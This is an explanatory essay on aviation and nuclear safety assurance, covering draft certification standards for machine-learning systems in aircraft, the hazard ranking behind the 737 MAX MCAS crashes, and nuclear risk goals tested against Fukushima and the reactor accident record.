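Development assurance suits software that people write from requirements. An engineer who trains a neural network to find runways in camera images never writes a rule for recognising a runway. Training sets millions of numbers, and no one can trace a particular number to a requirement. Code coverage is also of little help, because the program mostly multiplies and adds, and a single image may run nearly every statement. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review by the engineering standards body SAE International, set out why developers cannot reliably use the existing standards for such systems.

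SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a new standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still rank the possible failures of the aircraft's functions, and they cannot use the standard for anything above level C. The committee says it set this limit because the technology is new.

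Under the draft, a system would need system-level requirements on performance and data quality, a controlled development process, and a clear boundary around its machine-learning component. The draft also treats safety in machine learning as performance against set thresholds and accepted error, which brings back the measured error rate that the older standard had abandoned. At level C, the corresponding limit is one failure per 100,000 flight hours, which could be checked with a large fleet or a good simulator. It is hard to decide what counts as a separate test, however. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 images but may show only one runway in one kind of weather, so a network can classify them all correctly and still fail in fog.

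The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026, and ELISA's June slides, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), also give the end of the year. A second issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

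The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, calls its approach learning assurance. It adapted the usual development cycle so that engineers check the data and the trained model as well as the finished software. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it expects:

- a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work
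- data that represent those conditions, with controls on selection and labelling
- tests of whether the model copes with examples it has not seen and with disturbed inputs
- monitoring in service for drift in the data and loss of performance.

The evidence required rises with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. EASA says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, but the paper sets no failure rate for a model and no length of test. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, the first of two stages according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026 the agency published a further draft of its technical guidance for ten weeks of comment, extending it to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Both documents are proposals.

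The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also separates systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. It favours starting with less critical uses and building on industry standards as experience accumulates. It sets out principles and planned work but no new method for applicants to show compliance.

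## The list of failure conditions and the 737 MAX, 1996–2024

A limit of one in a billion guards against a failure condition only if somebody has listed that condition and ranked its severity correctly. If engineers list 80 catastrophic conditions for a new airplane and show that each is extremely improbable, their analysis doesn't cover an 81st that nobody thought of. If they rank a catastrophic condition as less severe, they hold it to too lenient a limit. Boeing made this second mistake with a flight-control function on its 737 MAX, and two of the airplanes crashed within five months.

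### A hazard assessment for pitch trim

Airplane makers list and rank an aircraft's failure conditions in a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of the aircraft's functions. They begin it early in the design, so they first ask what the airplane has to do and how that could go wrong, and only later which parts might break.

An airliner's horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at its tail, tilts to balance the airplane as its speed and loading change. This adjustment is called pitch trim, and without it the pilots would have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column to hold the nose level. They trim with switches on their control wheels, and the autopilot and other automatic functions can also move the stabilizer.

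The engineers first ask how the function could fail. It could stop, work at the wrong speed, activate when it should not, or give the pilots false information. They then judge how each failure would affect the airplane and the people in it. The rankings in this simplified example are illustrative, because real rankings depend on the design.

| Failure condition | Likely effect | Ranking | Limit per flight hour |
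|---|---|---|---|
| Trim responds slowly | Slightly more work for the pilots | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Electric trim stops working | Pilots trim by hand for the rest of the flight | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Trim moves unasked, and the pilots stop it at once | Smaller safety margins, more work | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cockpit shows the wrong trim setting at takeoff | Nose rises too early or too late | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
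| Trim moves unasked until the pilots cannot hold the nose up | Loss of the airplane | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

Unasked movement appears twice because its effect depends on how far the stabilizer travels before somebody stops it.

The ranking sets both the limit and how much the maker must do to prove that the design meets it. For a major condition, the FAA will usually accept an appraisal of the design and a good service history if the equipment resembles what other airplanes already use. A catastrophic condition normally needs a detailed analysis, and no single failure may cause it.

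The engineers analyse causes only after ranking the failure conditions, and the ranking can determine whether the airplane needs a second sensor. Suppose a false sensor reading can make the trim run away, and the sensor gives one once in 200,000 hours. If the engineers rank a runaway as major, one sensor is good enough. If they rank it as hazardous, the sensor fails 50 times too often. If they rank it as catastrophic, the sensor fails 5,000 times too often, and the rule against single failures would forbid relying on it however reliable it was. A computer that acted only when two independent sensors agreed would cause a runaway about once in 40 billion hours, which satisfies all three limits.

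### Why the list depends on judgment

In its 2024 circular, the FAA calls identifying and classifying failure conditions "necessarily qualitative", although engineers may then use numbers to estimate how likely each condition is. The agency tells applicants that a complete list requires experienced engineering judgment and early discussion with the regulator.

For a simple system that resembles older ones, engineers can draw much of the list from service experience. For a complex system, they have to imagine the effects of every possible failure, alone and in combination, and there are soon too many combinations to study. A list of 200 conditions contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Several conditions that are minor or major separately can be catastrophic together, so somebody has to decide which combinations to study. A failure that causes several conditions at once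 is easy to miss if a different team assesses each system. One of the circular's examples is a faulty sensor that feeds more than one system.

Engineers can check the list of failure conditions with a failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the parts and works out what happens when each one fails. The FAA warns that this usually covers only the dominant ways a part can fail. For example, an engineer may consider the loss of a signal but overlook an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to detect the loss. Analysts cannot examine every part of a modern microchip, so they consider its functions instead and may assume, to be safe, that any failure of the chip causes the condition they are worried about. Fault trees can uncover obscure causes of a condition, but an analyst has to name the condition before drawing the tree.

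### Where the rules do without probabilities

In some cases the FAA has concluded that nobody can list the relevant situations or measure how often they arise, so it asks for something else.

| Case | Why the FAA asks for no probability | What the applicant shows instead |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment | Too many different events can lead to an evacuation | Particular design features or a demonstrated reliability |
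| Single brake failures that lengthen the stop | The circumstances vary too much to determine how often they arise or how they end | The airplane stops within twice the normal braking distance |
| Mistakes by pilots or mechanics | The FAA does not consider the calculation feasible | Specialists' judgment that people will notice the problem and can deal with it in time |
| Physically implausible single failures | The FAA forbids probabilistic arguments here | Reasoning that any knowledgeable, experienced person would accept |

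The brake rule replaces a risk estimate with something close to a pass/fail test. If an airplane normally needs 1,000 metres of braking to stop, it must stop within 2,000 metres after a single failure. Engineers can check this by disabling part of the brakes and measuring the stopping distance, whereas calculating the risk of an accident would require knowing how often each brake failure coincides with each combination of runway length, weight and ice. They learn less about accidents from the test, because an airplane that passes can still run off a short runway. The exception covers only stopping distance. If a burst hydraulic line also keeps the spoilers from rising, the ordinary probability rule applies to that failure.

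The treatment of pilots' mistakes also affects how engineers rank other failures, because they may rank a failure lower if a crew can recognise and correct it. Suppose a failure would destroy the airplane unless the pilots intervened, and the maker ranks it as major because it expects them to. The failure may then happen as often as once in 100,000 hours. The resulting crashes would stay within one in a billion hours only if crews got the response wrong no more than once in 10,000 times. Makers do not have to demonstrate that figure, because the FAA lets them assume in the analysis that crews will always carry out a response that specialists have approved.

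### How Boeing ranked MCAS

The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, is a version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and found in tests that they and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if that angle becomes too large. Boeing's remedy included a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down.

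MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It relied on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. The pilots could stop it with their trim switches, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests found unacceptable behaviour near a stall.

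According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing ranked unwanted MCAS operation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. When Boeing changed MCAS for low speeds in March 2016, its pilots tried the failure again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the ranking.

The FAA also asked a panel of regulators from nine other jurisdictions, NASA members and its own staff to review the airplane's approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) noted that Boeing had ranked the loss of MCAS as minor and one other MCAS failure as hazardous. To get the hazardous failure under 1 in 10 million, Boeing multiplied its probability by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the airplane would be in a particular part of its flight envelope (its range of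 speeds and manoeuvres). With that allowance, a system failure that happened once in 10,000 hours would pass, although without it the failure would be too frequent even for a major condition. The panel said that this was not standard practice and that the FAA had published the 1 in 1,000 figure to help testers choose which cases to fly.

Boeing based the major ranking on the assumption that pilots would notice unwanted trim by the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and would trim against it immediately. It also assumed that if the unwanted trim continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorised procedure, which includes cutting off the electric trim with two switches.

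Boeing tested these assumptions by making the simulator's stabilizer move as MCAS would move it. The NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated a false sensor reading, which would also have set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and alerts that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude. Boeing's pilots therefore responded to the stabilizer movement without the confusion of these other warnings.

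Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move slightly more than one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. The one-second and three-second figures came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three-second figure to a time, decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and found no study that supported either figure. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to deal with abnormal events, even ones they were expecting. But the guidance required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

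### Two crashes and an estimate between them

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, more than twice the time Boeing had allowed for pilots to respond. The crew trimmed it back up and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

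A different crew had flown the same airplane with the same fault on its previous flight. The crew trimmed against the first nose-down movement, but the captain did not cut off the electric trim until after several more. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The NTSB found that this crew's response did not match Boeing's assumptions either, though people who blame the accident pilots can cite the flight as proof that the expected response worked.

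The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7. It described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the trim cut off.

In December the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The House of Representatives' transportation committee made the figure public a year later. If the fleet flew 300 million hours, as in the earlier example, that would be one crash in 20 million hours, a rate 50 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react in time. FAA analysts had therefore put a number on crew error, although the agency's certification guidance did not consider this feasible. The assumed failure rate of 1 in 100 crews was also 100 times the 1 in 10,000 that would have justified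 ranking the failure as major.

The FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing revised the software. Taken at face value, the estimate made a short delay look tolerable. If 350 airplanes each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would log about 390,000 hours in four and a half months. At one crash in 20 million hours, the chance of another crash in that time would be about 2 percent.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Its left sensor had jumped to a reading 59 degrees higher than the right. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew apparently cut off the electric trim. By then the stabilizer was so far out of balance that the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The manual trim wheel gets harder to turn as the speed and the imbalance increase, and the Joint Authorities Technical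 Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that resistance. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim seems to have come back on. MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the airplane dived.

The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Two of the three flights with this fault that the NTSB examined ended in a crash. If only one crew in 10,000 responded wrongly, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would be about 3 in 100 million. The sample is small, and it is biased because investigators examined these flights as a result of the crashes. Even so, it makes it very hard to believe that crews would fail as rarely as the major ranking required.

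### A failed method or a misapplied one

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States on March 13, 2019. Investigators and Congress then argued about whether the certification method was at fault or Boeing and the FAA had used it badly.

The evidence that the rules were misused is extensive. They would have forbidden the design if Boeing had ranked unwanted MCAS operation as catastrophic, because one faulty sensor could cause it. They also required the analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive, but Boeing's simulator tests left out most of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessment as MCAS changed, and had spread its description of MCAS across so many documents that the FAA could not easily see what the system did. The panel thought the FAA would probably have asked for a special review if its technical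 staff had understood that MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way. It thought that review would probably have identified the danger of the stabilizer overpowering the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves.

The FAA was also poorly placed to notice. It lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. Its own staff at first handled the safety documents on MCAS, but it later delegated them to Boeing. Forty-five FAA staff, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation. The panel found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some employees acting for the FAA. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decided on training did not fully understand the function.

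The House committee's majority staff published a harsher final report on Boeing in September 2020. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS operation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA. If the report is right, Boeing had direct evidence against its own ranking four years before it reviewed that ranking and left it unchanged.

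There is also good evidence that the method itself was deficient. Boeing took its main assumptions about pilots from FAA guidance and used them on all its models, so another airplane could contain the same mistake without anyone breaking a rule. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to have manufacturers check the assumptions behind every US-certified airliner type. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the airplane and what the crews did. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study had warned that nobody had a satisfactory way to assess human error in a particular design.

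The rules for modified airplanes also had a gap. Because the MAX was a version of an older type, Boeing had to show compliance for the parts it had changed and for areas those changes affected. Adding MCAS did not affect the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as on the previous model, but it made them far more important because a false reading could now move the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for modified airplanes, and recommended extending those rules to areas that affect a change.

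The better explanation combines the two. The guidance allowed Boeing to make a false assumption about pilots, and the poor documents, delegated reviews and untested warnings removed the chances to catch it. Misuse alone cannot explain the four-second assumption, because a conscientious engineer could have taken it straight from the guidance. But the guidance did not require Boeing to rely on a single sensor, and an engineer who had simulated the whole failure would have had reason to doubt the ranking.

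Boeing never held the dangerous failure to the limit of one in a billion, so the probability limits themselves were not the problem, and the crashes provide little evidence about whether that figure is right.

### The 2020 law and the 2024 rule

Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020. The function now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabilizer farther than the pilots can counter with the column. The first two changes address the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands, which the FAA (2021) placed at the top of its list of safety issues.

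In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command, and gives the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. Congress also told the agency to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them.

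The FAA rewrote its main rule on system safety in August 2024, but most of that work long predated the MAX. It had asked an advisory group in 1996 to revise the rule, and Europe adopted the group's proposals in 2003. The FAA still had not adopted them when it certified the MAX, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained in 2019 that the delay let applicants use "geriatric guidance". *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the FAA changed the rule partly because different systems had been subject to different safety criteria, which left gaps as designers connected the systems. The old rules also did not prevent the FAA from approving an airplane on which a hidden failure could combine with one more to cause a catastrophe.

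Suppose a hidden failure is present on one flight in ten, and a second failure that would then destroy the airplane happens once in 100 million hours. On one-hour flights, both would occur together about once in a billion hours, which meets the numerical limit. But on one flight in ten, a single further failure would destroy the airplane. The new rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and to limit the rest, generally so that the chance of one being present is no more than 1 in 1,000. To stay within that limit, a part that fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours would need a check about every 100 hours.

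This would not have stopped Boeing's mistake, because the MAX's sensor fault was not hidden in this sense. A single failure could trigger MCAS, and the rule against single failures already covered that. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the new rule addresses, and none dates from the MAX investigations. One, from 2014, asked the agency to make sure that applicants justified the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology.

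The FAA's accompanying circular is more relevant to the MAX. It tells makers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning, to consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and to consider what happens if the crew acts late or does nothing. It also says makers should not rely on pilots' actions in place of proper system design. A maker that followed this advice would have had to consider what a crew would do if a faulty sensor set off MCAS, the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings together.

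The circular still treats the crew's response as certain once the specialists are satisfied, and it sets no figure for how often real crews must respond correctly. The NTSB had asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions. Until manufacturers have such methods, the ranking of a failure that pilots are supposed to correct will depend on whether the reviewers have enough information and independence to challenge it.

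## Nuclear and aviation accident records are set against the numbers, 1998–2026

Two crashes exposed Boeing's mistake on the 737 MAX within two years of its entering service, because a popular new airliner soon flies hundreds of thousands of hours. Reactors accumulate operating hours much more slowly. By 2026 all the power reactors ever built had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, or 175 million hours, which the world's airliners fly in roughly two years. Nuclear regulators have therefore relied more on calculation than aviation regulators have, with few severe accidents to check it against.

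### Stand-ins for the health objectives

The 1986 health objectives limit the risk of death to people living near a plant. To estimate that risk, an analyst first estimates the core damage frequency, which is how many accidents per year are expected to severely damage the reactor's fuel. The analyst then estimates how often the containment would fail after such an accident and how much radioactive material would escape. Finally, the analyst models how the material would spread downwind, predicts who would leave in time, and estimates deaths from the doses received by those who stayed.

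The NRC looked for measures that would let analysts stop before the third stage. In 1990 the Commission called a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a very useful benchmark for judging rules on accident prevention. Its proposed limit on large releases, 1 in a million per reactor-year, was harder to use because nobody had defined "large". In 1993 the NRC staff reported that any definition would make that limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop trying to write one. The staff turned to the large early release frequency, which counts only significant releases before people nearby can evacuate. In 1997 they proposed a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for this measure.

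Kim and Kim (2018), in *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants*, set out the arithmetic that connects these figures to the health objectives. It uses the highest risks of death to neighbours that the NRC found in its five-plant study:

- Prompt death: 1 in 100,000 early releases a year × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million, against an objective of 5 in 10 million.
- Death from cancer: 1 in 10,000 core damage accidents a year × 0.004 = 4 in 10 million, against an objective of 2 in a million.

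A plant that meets both stand-ins should therefore meet both objectives, provided that its neighbours are no worse placed than those in the study.

The stand-ins are easier to estimate because they do not require forecasting the weather or how people will behave on blocked roads. Core damage also depends mostly on equipment that plant staff test regularly. Estimates of the early release frequency are less certain because they depend on how molten fuel and failing containments behave, but they still do not require those forecasts.

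A late release of radioactive material can stay within both health objectives and still severely contaminate a region. In 2000 the NRC's staff considered a separate goal for land contamination and advised against it because the tools for predicting such contamination were weak. The Commission has not changed the policy statement since 1986, and in 2001 it declined to add the two surrogate measures for the health objectives.

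### How much extra risk a plant may add

The NRC first issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 in August 1998, according to its *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998). Plant owners can use the guide to justify changes to their licence conditions, such as testing a pump less often. The current edition, *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* (2018), sorts changes by how much they raise the two frequencies.

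| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's totals are below 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |
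| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose an emergency pump fails unnoticed once in 50,000 hours. It is out of action about 0.7 percent of the time with monthly tests and about 2.2 percent with quarterly tests. If the plant needs that pump to prevent core damage once in 5,000 years, switching from monthly to quarterly tests adds about 3 in a million per year to the core damage frequency, which puts the request in the middle row.

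The NRC describes the lines between the rows as "intentionally blurry" and reviews a request more closely as it nears a line. Besides passing the numerical test, the owner has to show that the plant keeps several layers of protection, that one cause can't disable duplicate equipment, and that the change does not rely too heavily on procedures in place of hardware.

The same allowances apply to safe and less safe plants, so a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in a million could raise it nearly elevenfold and stay in the middle row. South Korea and Hungary are stricter with such plants. According to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), South Korea readily allows a plant below 1 in a million only an increase smaller than its existing frequency, and Hungary allows no increase.

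### What an analysis leaves out

The NRC divides the uncertainty in a risk assessment into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values fed into the model, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns the choice of model, such as the one used for how operators behave under stress. Completeness uncertainty concerns whether accident sequences are missing, and is difficult or impossible to measure because those sequences have not been analysed.

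An analyst may deliberately leave fires, or accidents while the reactor is shut down, out of a risk model, and can later add them, apply a stricter limit, or argue that they would not matter. Analysts leave out other influences because no method exists for modelling them. The NRC's example is how well an organisation is run. An analyst may also fail to think of something. A wider range around the final estimate does not cover that case, because the range describes only the accidents in the model. The NRC relies on layers of protection against failures that nobody foresaw.

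A small chance that a risk study has missed something serious can matter more than everything the study includes. Suppose an analyst calculates that tsunamis will damage a reactor's core once in 10 billion years, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study has overlooked something and the true frequency is once in 1,000 years. The average frequency is then about once in a million years, 10,000 times the calculated one. Any claim of once in 10 billion years therefore depends almost entirely on confidence that the study is complete.

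### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast from the power grid. Three of its six reactors were running. They shut down, and emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, where the main buildings of the first four reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. The plant lost the use of 12 of its 13 emergency generators because the water reached the generators themselves, the switchboards that distributed their power, or the pumps that cooled them. Without power the operators could not keep the fuel cool, and the cores of all three reactors that had been running melted over the next few days.

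Independent failures are very unlikely to have disabled the twelve generators that failed. If each generator failed independently one time in 20, those twelve would fail together about once in 4,000 trillion attempts. The surviving generator, which was air-cooled and stood on higher ground beside reactor 6, supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6.

In 2002 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated a tsunami height of 5.7 metres using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that was based largely on past tsunamis. That year a government panel of seismologists judged that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off that coast, and put the chance of one somewhere along it in the next 30 years at about 20 percent. When TEPCO's engineers applied that judgment to the plant in 2008, they got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The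 company put off building defences and asked the society to study the question further.

Reuters reported in March 2011 that TEPCO researchers had also estimated the probability that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences. On their most cautious assumptions, it was roughly 10 percent within 50 years, or about once in 475 years. This was not an estimate of core damage, since a wave slightly over the design height might not have reached the main buildings. But the estimated frequency was far too high to ignore beside a goal of 1 in 10,000 per year.

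The International Atomic Energy Agency found in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that the plant's risk assessment was limited in scope and did not consider flooding, including from tsunamis. Under Japanese safety guidance, designers also did not have to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators.

Risk analysts in the United States had already identified the kind of accident that happened at Fukushima, a loss of all alternating-current power. The NRC's 1990 study of five American plants included Peach Bottom, which has similar boiling-water reactors. It estimated Peach Bottom's core damage frequency from faults inside the plant at about 4.5 in a million per reactor-year, with roughly half of that coming from such power losses. But the estimate did not apply to a coastal site where one wave could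 disable everything at once.

It is less clear whether this was an unforeseeable omission or a refusal to act. The 2008 calculation shows that someone had considered the wave. TEPCO's managers doubted the seismologists' assessment on which it was based, and Japanese courts have split over whether that doubt was reasonable. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the order in 2025. In *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) blame a degraded safety culture and the belief that a plant was safe if it complied with the rules.

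The accident's radiation killed few if any people, but it contaminated a large area and drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. It would barely count against a limit on prompt deaths. The NRC's advisory committee recommended exploring a larger role for economic harm in regulation, with three members dissenting, but in 2013 the NRC kept its existing framework and only updated its guidance on costs and benefits.

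### Counting core melts

Researchers have estimated how often severe accidents happen by dividing the number so far by the reactor-years of operation. In *Empirical Risk Analysis of Severe Reactor Accidents in Nuclear Power Plants after Fukushima* (2012), Jan Christian Kaiser estimated 21 severe accidents in 100,000 reactor-years, with a 95 percent range from 4 to 62. In *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (2012), Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, counted melted reactors instead. They left out Three Mile Island because little radioactive material escaped. The last two rows of the table show the same calculation for wider counts.

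| What is counted, up to 2011 | Number | Approximate reactor-years | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (Kaiser) | 3 | 14,000 | 4,800 |
| Reactors that melted at Chernobyl and Fukushima (Lelieveld and colleagues) | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 |
| Reactors that melted in all three accidents | 5 | 14,500 | 2,900 |
| The same, plus four smaller melts | 9 | 14,500 | 1,600 |

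The smaller melts happened between 1966 and 1980 at Fermi 1 in Michigan, at the experimental Lucens plant in Switzerland, and twice at Saint-Laurent in France. They damaged only part of the fuel.

Whether to count three accidents or five reactors depends on the purpose. An estimate of the chance that a given reactor will melt down should include all three reactors at Fukushima. But those meltdowns were not independent, so a statistical test that treats them as separate events overstates the strength of the evidence.

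If reactors worldwide had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 18 percent, so the record is compatible with the goal. If the true frequency were 1 in 100,000, as many plants calculate, the chance would be about 1 in 2,200. Suvrat Raju, a physicist, made a similar comparison with Bayesian methods in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) and concluded that the record ruled out the industry's figures with very high confidence, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety between periods and regions. Kaiser thought his own rate compatible with a risk assessment of a typical German reactor, though his range is wide enough to be compatible with many other estimates.

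Defenders of the calculations object that the sample mixes dissimilar plants. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that could become unstable at low power and had no full containment. Fukushima stood on a coast prone to large tsunamis, and Three Mile Island's operators had worse training and instruments than operators have had since. These are good reasons to think that a modern inland plant is safer than the average, but poor reasons to drop the accidents altogether, because an analyst who excludes Chernobyl must also exclude the safe years of similar Soviet reactors. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argued in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that experts can distance themselves from any accident in this way, by attributing it to particular people, a particular plant or a problem since fixed. Each explanation may be true, but nobody had excluded the plant before its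 accident.

Reactors may also have become safer. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), found that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell significantly after Chernobyl. However, the two costliest accidents cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 put together, so the lower rate is weak evidence about the largest accidents. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) criticised methods that treat accidents as independent, and their own model gave more weight to recent years. In that model, Fukushima raised the estimated chance of a core melt in the following year tenfold.

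No power reactor has melted down since 2011, over roughly 6,000 reactor-years of operation. If the meltdown frequency were still 1 in 4,800 reactor-years, there would be a nearly 30 percent chance of seeing none in that period, so the record is weak evidence of improvement.

### The airliner record

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If flights average two and a half hours, that is about one fatal accident per 14 million flight hours. The British allowance from the 1960s was one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours from system failures alone. At 2024 traffic, that would permit about ten catastrophes a year, more than the seven fatal accidents from all causes.

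This record is far better than the limits require, but it does not confirm that each failure condition occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, because the world's airliners have different systems and together take about ten years to fly that many hours.

Calculated rates for new equipment have sometimes been badly wrong. Boeing had estimated that a lithium-ion battery on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In February 2013 the NTSB reported that this had happened on two airplanes the month before, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the true rate were one in 10 million hours, the chance of two or more such events in 100,000 hours would be about 1 in 20,000. Nobody died, and Boeing put the batteries in steel enclosures vented to the outside.

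Concorde, the airplane for which regulators first drew up their numerical limits, made about 90,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. In 2000 a burst tyre led to a fuel fire and a crash that killed 113 people. This one fatal crash gives Concorde a fatal accident rate more than sixty times the 2024 average, though a rate based on one event is very uncertain.

### Downer's argument

Downer developed a wider explanation in his book *Rational Accidents* (2024). He accepts that the statistics show airliners to be extraordinarily reliable, but denies that tests and calculations could have established this beforehand. He argues that tests are too short, and that models depend on assumptions that may be wrong in ways engineers cannot yet know. One of his examples is the Aloha Airlines 737 that lost part of its cabin roof in 1988, after small cracks in the aluminium joined up in a way its designers had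 not anticipated.

In his account, the reliability comes from the way manufacturers change their designs. A new airliner keeps most features of the last one, so decades of service experience still apply to it. Because airlines fly large fleets of similar airplanes, failures come to light, investigators find the causes, and engineers correct them on thousands of airplanes. The confidence expressed in the calculation comes from this process.

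Downer argues that reactors have neither advantage. There are a few hundred of them, in many versions, and they add about 400 reactor-years annually. Society also cannot tolerate as many reactor accidents as aviation learned from. On this view, a reactor's calculated safety lacks the experience that makes an airliner's believable, even if the engineers and the mathematics are equally good.

One reply is that reactors have an easier target to meet. The number of accidents so far shows that the world has enough operating experience to test a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. That experience is much less useful for testing the figure of 1 in 100,000 for large early releases, and hardly useful at all for testing the 1 in 10 million claimed for new designs.

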